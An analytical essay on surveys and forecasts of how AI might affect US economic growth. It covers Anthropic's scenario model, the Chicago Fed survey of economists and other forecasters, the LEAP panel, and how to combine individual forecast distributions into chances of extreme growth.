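The published quartiles suggest that the correlation between answers to different questions in the real survey is fairly weak. If the same people ranked high on every question, entering the 75th-percentile answers into the model together would reproduce the 75th-percentile result. With those answers and full employment, the model's equations put GDP about 44 percent above the no-AI path. The actual 75th percentile is 19 percent, and unemployment explains only a small part of the difference. Many people who are very optimistic about one aspect of AI are evidently less optimistic about the others.

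### Why the mean is higher than the median

Multiplying answers together moves high results further from the middle than low ones. The middle respondent in the first row has a product of 0.054. If each of the three answers were multiplied by 1.5, the product would rise to 0.182. If each were divided by 1.5, it would fall to 0.016. The rise is more than three times as large as the fall, although the answers changed by the same factor.

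Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(m × d × a) = ln m + ln d + ln a

Sums of several loosely related quantities tend to follow a bell curve. When the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, the quantity itself has a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Its mean is always above its median:

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If s is 1, about two thirds of people have results between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median, and the mean is 1.65 times the median. Correlation between the answers increases s, because high answers then reinforce one another. This raises the mean even if the median stays the same.

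The survey results have this lopsided shape. The 75th percentile for GDP is 10.4 points above the median, while the 25th is only 5.6 points below it. The results aren't exactly log-normal, because the conversion rules cap the affected share at 0.59 and many people expect no time savings.

Korinek and colleagues don't report a mean, but the quartiles can be used to estimate it roughly. If results are spread evenly within each of the lower three quarters, the mean GDP gain is at least 10 percent even if nobody in the top quarter goes above 19 percent. Since some people certainly do, the true mean is probably a good deal higher.

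A few careless or joking respondents could also pull the mean up. The questionnaire's highest answers imply that GDP would more than double, so one person who chose them all would add more to the mean than ten people with median results. Morning Consult tried to screen out careless respondents with a minimum completion time and attention-check questions.

The questionnaire's layout also makes it unlikely that the high results come from people who ticked the same position in every question. In the order in which Korinek and colleagues list the options, a person who always ticked the first one would say that AI can already do all eight tasks, but also that people will use it for less than 10 percent of them and that it makes work slower. The model would convert those answers into a GDP gain of under 2 percent. A person who always ticked the last option would answer "not sure" about AI's abilities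 and be excluded from the calculation.

### How many people hold views near the extreme scenario

Anthropic says around 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario, but it doesn't define "in line with". Korinek and colleagues give no such share in their paper. The definition matters because there are at least two reasonable ways to count.

One approach is to count the people whose answers lead to GDP at least 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, which is the scenario's outcome. The published quartiles allow a rough estimate. If the upper half of the results follows a log-normal curve through the median of 8.6 percent and the 75th percentile of 19 percent, about 13 percent of respondents exceed 32.4 percent. The same method applied to the extra growth in 2030 gives about 14 percent. These estimates could easily be off by several points, because Korinek and colleagues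 round the quartiles and the shape of the curve is a guess.

The other way is to count the people whose answers all match the scenario's assumptions. The scenario's affected share of 0.50 corresponds to about seven of the eight tasks. TecnoAndroid's figures for regular AI users and for people who have never used AI at work suggest between 28 and 56 percent of adults expect at least that much. About a quarter of respondents put adoption above the scenario's 60 percent. About a quarter think a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, which is the lowest answer above the scenario's gain per use.

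Only 2 to 4 percent of respondents would hold all three of those views if the views were unrelated, compared with nearly a quarter if they always went together. The share would be smaller still if respondents also had to expect AI to replace the worker in 90 percent of its uses, because three quarters of them put that figure at 65 percent or less.

Anthropic's 10 percent is plausible under the first definition, but under the second only if the answers are fairly strongly correlated. The two definitions also count different people. If someone expects AI to do every task in a tenth of the time, their answers can imply the extreme scenario's GDP even with much lower adoption than the scenario assumes. That person expects extreme growth but not the extreme scenario, and might expect far less unemployment.

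### Running the model for each person

Running the model once per respondent keeps each person's answers together, so the results reflect any correlation between answers to different questions. But it can only include people who answered every question, which excluded about four in ten of those Morning Consult asked about 2030. The median for each question can include everyone who answered that question. Part of the gap between 10 percent and 8.6 percent in the first table may therefore come from using different people.

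This method also requires a model that gives sensible results for unusual combinations of answers, and the Anthropic model doesn't always do so. About 30 percent of respondents expect AI to save no time on a suitable task. Their answers imply no rise in TFP, but the model still moves the work that AI automates from people to capital, and the extra capital raises GDP. If one of these respondents gives median answers to the other questions, the model projects a GDP gain of about 5 percent.

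An employer would lose money by replacing a worker with an AI system that saves nothing, because in the model capital would become about 4 percent more expensive and workers about 3 percent cheaper. Korinek and colleagues mention in a footnote that firms keep work automated only while the saving outweighs this change in prices, but the equations they solve don't enforce this condition. If they did, these respondents' GDP gains would fall to zero, and the 25th percentile would probably fall from 3 percent to zero. The top of the distribution would hardly change. The range of opinion is therefore wider than the published quartiles suggest, and includes a large group whose answers imply no growth from AI.

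Once the individual runs exist, reporting more percentiles requires no new runs. The 25th and 75th percentiles describe the middle half of respondents but give almost no information about the most optimistic tenth. Adding the 90th and 95th percentiles, along with the shares of respondents above 10 and 15 percent growth, would show how many people expect extreme growth, and no one would have to interpret the phrase "in line with".

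The percentiles have to be calculated from the results, because entering the 90th-percentile answer to every question would describe a person who is in the top tenth on all of them, and such people may be very rare. This shortcut produced the 44 percent above, far more than the true 75th percentile of 19 percent.

### Grouping people by outlook

Percentiles show how far apart people's answers are, but respondents have to be grouped to show what kind of person holds each view. Sacher and colleagues compared US adults with Anthropic's own staff, 1,093 of whom gave answers complete enough for the model. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4 percent among US adults and 17.1 percent among staff. The median of a combined sample would depend mainly on how many people came from each group, and it might describe few people in either.

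An analyst could also sort the public into groups, such as people who expect capable AI and wide adoption, people who expect capable AI that few firms use, and people who expect little from AI. Clark's view belongs in the second group. Each group would then have a scenario that its members might recognize as their own.

Groups need to be large enough to analyze. A tenth of the 3,259 respondents is about 326 people, which is enough for a median but too few for reliable comparisons by age or occupation. The analyst also has to choose the groups before looking at the growth figures, because a group selected for expecting high growth will show high expected growth by definition.

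The groups should also answer under the same conditions. The public survey had a "not sure" option, while the staff survey only let people skip questions. Sacher and colleagues also weighted only the public's answers. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap of nearly 12 percentage points, but either could matter if the gap were smaller.

Time savings contributed most to the difference between staff and the public, but because the factors are multiplied, the size of each contribution can depend on the order in which the factors are changed. For example, going from the substantial scenario's answers to the extreme scenario's raises the product from 0.054 to 0.24. The gain per use accounts for 0.042 of that increase if it is changed first and 0.105 if it is changed last, when AI already reaches more work. For a fair comparison, an analyst has to average over the possible orders or at least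 report which one they used.

Grouping doesn't remove the original problem, because people within a group still give different combinations of answers. The analyst has to run the model for each person and then take the median within each group.

### A share of respondents is not a probability

The survey recorded one answer to each question about what people expect, and had no question about how sure they were. A respondent whose answers lead to 4 percent growth might think 15 percent growth is impossible, or might give it a one-in-four chance. So the figure of around 10 percent of respondents shouldn't be read as a 10 percent chance of extreme growth.

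Suppose an interviewer asks ten people for the probability of extreme growth and counts those who consider it more likely than not.

| The ten people's probabilities | Share who expect extreme growth | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| One says 60%, nine say 1% | 10% | 6.9% |
| One says 60%, nine say 30% | 10% | 33% |
| All ten say 33% | 0% | 33% |

The first two groups have the same share of believers, but the average probability is almost five times as high in the second. In the third group nobody expects extreme growth, yet everyone considers it a serious possibility. (Averaging is only one way to combine people's probabilities.)

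The share also depends on who is surveyed. The median growth rate expected by Anthropic's staff is above the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent, so more than half of them expect faster growth than in that scenario. If the share were read as a probability, the chance of extreme growth would be above 50 percent according to the staff survey and around 10 percent according to a survey of the public, even though American growth in 2030 doesn't depend on who was surveyed.

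A larger sample can give a more precise estimate of how many people hold a given view, but it can't show whether they are right. In a representative survey of 3,259 people, the sampling error on a share of 10 percent is about one percentage point in either direction. In the first 48 hours after Anthropic published its scenario explorer, 23,075 people from 146 countries answered a short version of the questions on the website. That is seven times the number of Americans whose answers went into the published results, but the website respondents are not a representative sample because they chose to visit an AI company's website.

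The share of respondents who hold each extreme view is still useful for other purposes. A government needs it to estimate how many people might support preparing for mass unemployment, or might be saving less because they expect to be rich. To estimate how likely mass unemployment is, it needs probabilities from people, preferably ones with a good forecasting record.

Some surveys do ask for probabilities. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the average economist in the Chicago Fed survey gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. That doesn't mean 61 percent of economists expect it. Most may have given both slow and faster progress a substantial chance, and a survey that allowed only one answer would have hidden this.

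## Asking forecasters for growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Some surveys ask about growth directly instead of relying on a model. In late 2025, the Kent Clark Center asked two panels of prominent economists, one American and one European, whether they agreed that AI would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person over the next ten years. *AI and Growth* reports their answers, weighted by each economist's confidence. On the American panel, 46 percent agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European panel split almost the same way.

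The question did not define "substantial", and Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, was the only economist quoted who gave a number. He saw a better-than-even chance that AI would add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points to TFP growth, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. An economist who compares AI with that boom could share Blanchard's forecast and still disagree that the increase is substantial.

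An answer of "Uncertain" is no easier to convert, because it could come from someone who expects a moderate gain or from someone who thinks a boom and no gain are equally likely. Even Blanchard's answer gives only a lower limit for his middle estimate.

### Who took part

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 researchers from think tanks. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and most of those surveyed had finished in the top 2 percent of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

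The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Only 147 (3 percent) of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed it, and 26 of those did not meet the entry criteria. The response rate was 70 percent among superforecasters and 29 percent among the public. The researchers offered prizes for well-argued explanations but none for accuracy, which nobody can score until 2030.

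With a response rate of 3 percent, self-selection could be substantial. About 35 percent of the participating economists were from North America, compared with 55 percent of those on the researchers' lists, and the participants were also more junior and less often cited. The researchers tried to recruit Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them were in the final sample.

Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match their lists on years of experience and continent, which lowered the growth forecasts slightly. This weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI, though. An economist who thinks AI is overhyped may be less willing to spend a whole working day on a survey about it.

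The researchers also invited respondents to revise their answers if their probabilities didn't add up to 100 percent or their forecasts for the three scenarios were inconsistent with their unconditional forecast. They removed some of the forecasts that respondents left unrevised. These checks changed the medians very little.

### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The table gives some of the examples.

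| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Semi-autonomous labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research done in months or days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance software engineer |
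| Business and office work | Topping up an online grocery order | Managing complex business roles | Running a company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Unloading dishwashers in some homes | Doing the dishes as fast as a person | Working in any home or factory in the world |

An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

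Each respondent then imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the description that best matched reality, and estimated the chance that each description would be the most common choice. This is hard to estimate because each description combines several abilities. Software could match the rapid description while robots match the slow one, and the panelists would have to decide which matters more.

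The dates don't quite match either. The growth question labeled "2030" asks for the average annual rate from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, which is almost a year before the date of the AI descriptions. Most of the first year had also passed when the survey opened. A forecast of 3.3 percent can therefore allow for much faster growth toward the end of the period. If growth were 2.4 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 3.9 percent over the following three years for the five-year average to reach 3.3 percent.

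### What the forecasters expect

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups' average forecasts are surprisingly close. People who work on AI assign rapid progress a probability only two percentage points higher than economists do, and the public assigns it the highest probability. People within each group disagree a lot, which the averages don't show.

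The next table gives the median growth forecasts. For each forecast, respondents named the rate they thought growth was as likely to exceed as to fall below.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
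| General public, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| General public, 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The AI experts' forecasts differ much from those of the other groups only in the long run. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, AI experts expect growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s, while economists expect 3.5 percent. Even 3.5 percent would be high by recent standards, since the last ten-year period in which US growth averaged more than that ended in 2001.

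The economists also forecast several other measures.

| Economists' median forecast | Recent value | 2030, unconditional | 2030, slow | 2030, moderate | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 0.97% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.94% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
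| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 62.0% |

TFP growth of 2.5 percent would be faster than in the decades after the Second World War, when it averaged around 2 percent. GDP growth would still be slower than it was then, partly because fewer people would be working. The researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs in 2050 to rapid AI progress. They compared the participation rate of 55.0 percent under rapid progress with 59.2 percent under slow progress. In a population of 270 million people aged 16 and over, that 4.2-point gap comes to about 11 million, which they rounded down.

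The forecasts of AI-assisted work are the easiest to check early. Even in a scenario where AI outperforms every paralegal and customer service agent, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in less than a quarter of work hours at the start of 2030. The survey's starting point was 3.35 percent in late 2024, and the same team estimated 6.3 percent for the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising at that rate, it will reach about 13 percent by the start of 2030, which is what the economists forecast for moderate progress. This comparison is rough because the 2024 figure is only the midpoint of a wide range.

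### How one forecaster arrived at a figure

Karger and colleagues published some of the forecasters' written explanations, and one superforecaster set out a whole calculation.

This person assumed growth of 1 percent in 2026, because they expected a weak year, and an underlying rate of 2 percent after that. For 2027 to 2029, they added 1 percentage point of growth from AI under slow progress and 1.5 points under moderate progress, which gave average growth of 2.5 and 2.9 percent a year. They used as a guide an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI could make GDP up to 14 percent higher by 2030. For rapid progress, they added 3 points in every year, including 2026, and got 5 percent.

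The 5 percent forecast leaves out the weak year that the other two include, and it averages only 2026 to 2029, although the question also covers 2025. Including 2025 at 2.4 percent would lower it to about 4.5 percent. Much of the reasoning is also second-hand, since the size of the AI effect comes from PwC and depends on PwC's assumptions. If forecasters have read the same few reports, their forecasts are not independent, even when many people are surveyed.

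For 2050, the same forecaster used the 1949–1969 average growth rate of 5.3 percent for slow progress, multiplied it by 1.5 for moderate progress and roughly doubled it for rapid progress. The resulting 8 percent for moderate progress is about three times the superforecasters' median. Because the group's figure is a median, one unusual answer doesn't move it much, whether that answer comes from an unusual method, an arithmetic slip or an insight others missed.

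### Whether the scenarios add up to the overall forecast

An unconditional expectation is a probability-weighted average, and the economists' published figures for 2025–2029 fit that rule:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

For the AI experts, the same calculation gives 2.8 percent for 2025–2029, above their unconditional median of 2.5 percent, and 3.7 percent for 2045–2049, above their median of 3.0 percent.

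The AI experts haven't necessarily contradicted themselves, because the rule applies to means and the published growth figures are medians. Suppose a forecaster gives the three scenarios probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent and is certain that growth would be 2 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 10 percent under rapid progress. Their mean forecast is 3.5 percent, but their 50th percentile is 2.6 percent, because they see an 85 percent chance of growth at or below that rate. If their figure for rapid progress were 30 percent instead, the mean would rise to 6.5 percent and the 50th percentile would still be 2.6 percent.

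An unconditional median of 2.5 percent is therefore compatible with believing that rapid AI progress would bring explosive growth. Most of the economists' answers to the separate question about rapid progress rule out that belief.

Averaging across people causes a further problem, even with means. Karger and colleagues describe two hypothetical forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent otherwise, for a mean of 4.4 percent. The second gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent otherwise, for a mean of about 2.8 percent. The average of the two means is 3.6 percent. But combining the average probability (25 percent) with the average growth rates (7 percent with rapid progress and 2.2 percent without) gives 3.4 percent. This method underestimates the average whenever the people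 who consider rapid progress more likely also expect more growth from it.

Some of the economists' near-perfect match comes from the survey procedure, because the researchers had already invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them. This is another reason the match is weak evidence of careful forecasting.

### Comparison with official forecasts

Karger and colleagues compared the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029, 2.5 percent, with nine other forecasts. Eight of them are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, including those of the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund, Goldman Sachs and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces budget projections for Congress. Only the White House budget office's forecast, at 2.8 percent, is higher than the economists' median.

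AI could account for the whole difference in this period, since the economists' median forecast under slow AI progress is 2.0 percent, the same as the typical official forecast. But the official forecasters may also have assumed some benefit from AI, and some of their figures are for potential GDP, which is what the economy could produce without a recession or an overheated boom.

The gap is larger in the long run and harder to explain. For the late 2040s, the two available forecasts are 1.3 and 1.6 percent, while the economists forecast 2.5 percent. The economists' median forecast is still 2.0 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow. They may expect AI to catch up after 2030, or they may be more optimistic about the economy for other reasons.

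The economists expect a smaller share of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 than the CBO does. The CBO expects 62.2 percent, close to today's level, while the economists' median is 58.3 percent unconditionally and 59.2 percent with slow AI progress. Most of that gap therefore has little to do with the pace of AI up to 2030. With fewer workers, the economists' higher growth forecasts rely on higher productivity. They forecast TFP growth of 1.2 percent for 2025–2029 and 1.5 percent for the late 2040s, compared with CBO averages of 0.8 and 1.1 percent for about the same years.

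### From growth rates to GDP in 2050

Karger and colleagues calculate that US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion under the economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress and $43.7 trillion under their unconditional forecasts. They assume that the growth rate changes linearly from its 2025–2029 level to its 2045–2049 level.

These amounts imply a starting GDP of about $23.6 trillion, so they are apparently in 2017 prices. They can't be compared directly with the dollar amounts for Anthropic's scenarios, which are in 2025 prices. Their ratio, which doesn't depend on the price year, implies that GDP is 25 percent higher under rapid progress.

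That 25 percent understates how much the economists think the pace of AI progress matters, because the unconditional forecast already allows for moderate and rapid progress. If growth stayed at 2.0 percent throughout, their median under slow progress, GDP would reach about $38.7 trillion. GDP under rapid progress would be 41 percent higher than that. At the start of 2030, the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios would be 6.5 percent.

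| Forecasts used | GDP in 2050 (trillions) | Multiple of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, slow progress | about $38.7 | 1.6 |
| Economists, unconditional | $43.7 | 1.9 |
| Economists, rapid progress | $54.7 | 2.3 |
| AI experts, rapid progress | about $71 | 3.0 |

The figures marked "about" use the same method and starting point. The AI experts' forecasts imply that GDP triples in 25 years if AI progress is rapid. Nearly all of the difference from the economists' path arises after 2030, and the survey doesn't describe AI beyond that year. A forecaster who answers about the late 2040s therefore has to imagine two more decades of AI development, and two people who accept the same description of 2030 may imagine those decades very differently.

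### A second panel with higher odds of rapid progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), or LEAP, asks similar questions in monthly surveys of experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), superforecasters and members of the public. In its first results, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, compared with the 10.1 percent that economists expect in the Chicago Fed survey.

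LEAP ran a shortened version of the Chicago Fed survey from February 9 to March 2, 2026. Karger and colleagues compared the medians from the two surveys. Each cell of the table gives the median from their own survey first and LEAP's second.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth 2025–2029, unconditional | Growth 2025–2029, rapid | Growth 2045–2049, unconditional | Growth 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
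| Economists | 10% / 20% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.3% / 3.0% | 2.5% / 3.0% | 3.5% / 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% / 23% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.7% / 4.0% | 3.0% / 3.0% | 5.3% / 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% / 15% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.7% / 3.5% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 4.0% / 3.4% |
| General public | 19% / 20% | 2.4% / 2.5% | 3.5% / 3.8% | 3.0% / 3.0% | 4.5% / 5.0% |

The median economist in LEAP considers rapid progress twice as likely, yet forecasts the same growth for 2025–2029. Views about how likely rapid progress is can change a great deal without affecting the growth forecast if people expect little extra growth from it. With the Chicago Fed economists' figures, moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises expected growth by 0.10 × (3.3 − 2.0), or 0.13 points, and most people round their forecasts more coarsely than that. If these economists thought rapid progress meant growth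 of 15 percent, the same shift would add 1.3 points.

The higher probabilities may reflect a change of mind, since the Chicago Fed survey began four months earlier, before some of the winter's new AI systems came out. They may also reflect a difference in who was surveyed, since LEAP's economists may always have been more bullish about AI. LEAP can eventually settle this kind of question because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. It also includes 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the Chicago Fed survey. Their median forecast for 2025–2029 growth under rapid progress is 5.0 percent, the highest of any group.

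LEAP's earliest figures on the pace of progress need careful reading. The question asked people to predict other experts' judgments, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it presented that question. Someone who expects 20 percent of a future panel to choose the rapid description may still be certain that most of the panel will choose another one.

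A later wave ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. These economies have grown by about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. In February, the median for the United States across all of LEAP's experts was also 5.0 percent. The questions cover different sets of countries, so the match doesn't prove that expectations stayed the same, but there is no sign of a large increase. For emerging and developing economies, which grew by 4.4 percent in 2025, the median expert expects growth of close to 6 percent under rapid progress, about the rate they averaged in the 2000s.

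### The thresholds in late 2026

Parts of the slow description are already out of date. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has therefore probably reached or come close to the slow threshold, which is being able to do half of all one-day freelance jobs, four years before the date in the survey. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is far beyond writing a good literature review.

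The moderate and rapid thresholds are more demanding than they sound, because the AI has to be as cheap and reliable as a person. Agents that complete most five-day software jobs but cheat or fail on the rest fall short of doing "almost all" of them. Likewise, a robot that unloads a dishwasher in a demonstration doesn't count until it can do the job at a person's cost and without breaking more plates than a person would.

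AI at the end of 2030 may well match the rapid description for office work and a slower one for physical work. Karger and colleagues found that forecasters who departed from the written scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. None of the three conditional forecasts strictly applies to such a world, and the survey can't show how much of the expected growth would come from better software and how much from better robots.

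Anyone who now considers slow progress impossible can still use the economists' answers by dividing the 38.6 percent probability they gave it between the other two scenarios, in proportion to those scenarios' original probabilities. Moderate progress then has a probability of 77 percent and rapid progress 23 percent. If we treat the medians as means, expected growth for 2025–2029 is 0.77 × 2.6 + 0.23 × 3.3, or about 2.8 percent. Ruling out slow progress thus raises the economists' forecast by only about 0.3 percentage points. The AI experts' answers give about 3.2 percent.

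## Combining individual forecasts into a chance of extreme growth

The Chicago Fed survey's median growth forecasts stay below 6 percent a year even under rapid AI progress, but medians don't show how likely much faster growth is. To measure that, Karger and colleagues asked each respondent for 10th and 90th percentile forecasts, both for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. An analyst can combine these ranges in two ways, and the choice has the largest effect on the estimated chances of extreme outcomes.

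### Medians of percentiles and pooled distributions

Suppose three people forecast annual growth.

| | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Ben | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Carla | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Median of each percentile | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Pooled distribution | 1.5% | 3.1% | 8.4% |

One method is to take the median of each column. Here the result is identical to Ben's forecast and gives no weight to Carla's.

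The other method fits a probability curve to each person's three numbers and then averages the curves. Ana and Ben consider growth above 7 percent almost impossible, while Carla gives it a 90 percent chance, so the pooled chance is 30 percent, compared with practically zero when using the medians.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, uses a graph with growth rates along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side to explain the difference between averaging percentiles and pooling. Averaging percentiles averages people's curves horizontally, and pooling averages them vertically. A pooled distribution can have several peaks, and here it would have one near 2.5 percent and another at 8 percent.

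The table shows both methods applied to the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029.

| Economists' forecasts of annual growth | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, medians | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Unconditional, pooled | 0.7% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Rapid AI progress, medians | 1.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Rapid AI progress, pooled | 1.2% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

Under rapid progress, the methods differ mainly in the upper tail. A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile for growth at 7 percent or higher, which barely affects the median but widens the pooled distribution. For the late 2040s, the 90th percentile is 7.0 percent using the medians and 8.4 percent in the pooled distribution.

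The medians measure how uncertain a typical economist is. The pooled distribution is the result of picking an economist at random and then drawing a growth rate from that economist's curve, so it includes disagreement between economists as well as each one's own uncertainty. It is the natural choice for estimating a group's chance of extreme growth, because a minority view counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

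### Which method forecasts better

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that averaging the probabilities of different well-calibrated forecasters always produces a forecast that is not well calibrated.

A weather example shows why. It rains on half of all days, and one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance every day. Another checks the radar and gives 90 percent on half of the days and 10 percent on the rest. It rains on 90 percent of the days given 90 percent and on 10 percent of the others, so both forecasters are well calibrated. Their average is either 70 or 30 percent, but it rains on 90 percent of the days when the average is 70, because averaging loses some of the information from the radar.

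When forecasters give full distributions, the same problem makes the pooled range too wide, as *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains. Ranjan and Gneiting propose adjusting the average to correct for the problem, but estimating the right adjustment requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which nobody has for growth under advanced AI.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) tested both approaches on professional forecasts of US GDP growth and inflation. Averaging the percentiles gives the same mean as pooling but always a narrower range, and it forecast better even when the pooled range was already too narrow. Karger and colleagues cite this evidence to support using percentile medians in their main results.

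Other evidence, however, favors pooling distributions over averaging percentiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested whether the combined ranges were statistically accurate in 49 studies of expert judgment. Averaged percentiles failed the test at the 5 percent level in 28 studies, while pooled distributions with equal weights failed in only 2. This is probably because individual experts are often overconfident. Averaging their percentiles keeps the ranges too narrow, while pooling widens them whenever the experts disagree.

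The result that applies to AI depends on how overconfident the forecasters are. Professional forecasters predict GDP a year or so ahead and soon learn how accurate they were. Economists have had no such practice forecasting an economy in which AI outperforms people at most tasks. Overconfidence seems the greater danger here, which favors the pooled distribution for judging extreme outcomes, even if the medians are more accurate near the middle.

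### The chance of growth above 10 percent

Karger and colleagues chart the pooled distributions for all four groups and label the share that lies above 10 percent growth.

| Pooled chance that growth averages over 10% a year | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2045–2049, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
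| AI experts | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 3.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| General public | 2.0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

If AI progress is rapid, the AI experts see about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s, twice the economists' figure. The paper's text puts the AI experts' 90th percentile at 10 percent or more in both periods. That fits the 10.4 percent figure for the late 2040s but not the 3.5 percent figure for the earlier period, so the text is probably wrong about the earlier period. The economists also see a 3.5 percent chance that GDP shrinks on average over 2025–2029 despite rapid progress, more than twice the chance they give to growth above 10 percent.

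Ten percent is a high threshold for 2025–2029 because it applies to a five-year average. If growth were ordinary in 2025 and 2026, the economy would have to grow by about 15 percent in each of the next three years to reach it. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario averages about 8 percent over the five years. The economists' pooled chance of growth exceeding 8 percent under rapid progress is somewhere between 1.5 and 10 percent.

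The unconditional figures for 2025–2029 can't be right. On average, AI experts give rapid progress a 16.1 percent chance, and the pooled chance of growth above 10 percent is then 3.5 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 percent, which should be the minimum for the overall chance, since growth could also exceed 10 percent without rapid AI progress. The chart shows 0.0 percent. (Multiplying group averages is legitimate here because the pooled curve for rapid progress gives more weight to people who think rapid progress is likely.)

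The products are probably better estimates than those in the unconditional columns. The products range from 0.2 percent for economists to 0.6 percent for AI experts in 2025–2029, and from 0.7 to 1.7 percent in the late 2040s.

### What the curve and the cap hide

The mismatch arises because Karger and colleagues fit a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, to each person's growth forecasts. If someone expects ordinary growth unless AI takes off, their distribution has a main peak near 2.5 percent and a small second peak at much higher growth, which a normal distribution can't represent because it has only one peak.

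The bell curve also fits lopsided answers badly. A forecaster whose three percentiles are 2, 3 and 10 percent thinks growth could be much further above the middle forecast than below it. The closest bell curve by least squares has percentiles of 1, 5 and 9 percent, so it raises the middle forecast and lowers the high one.

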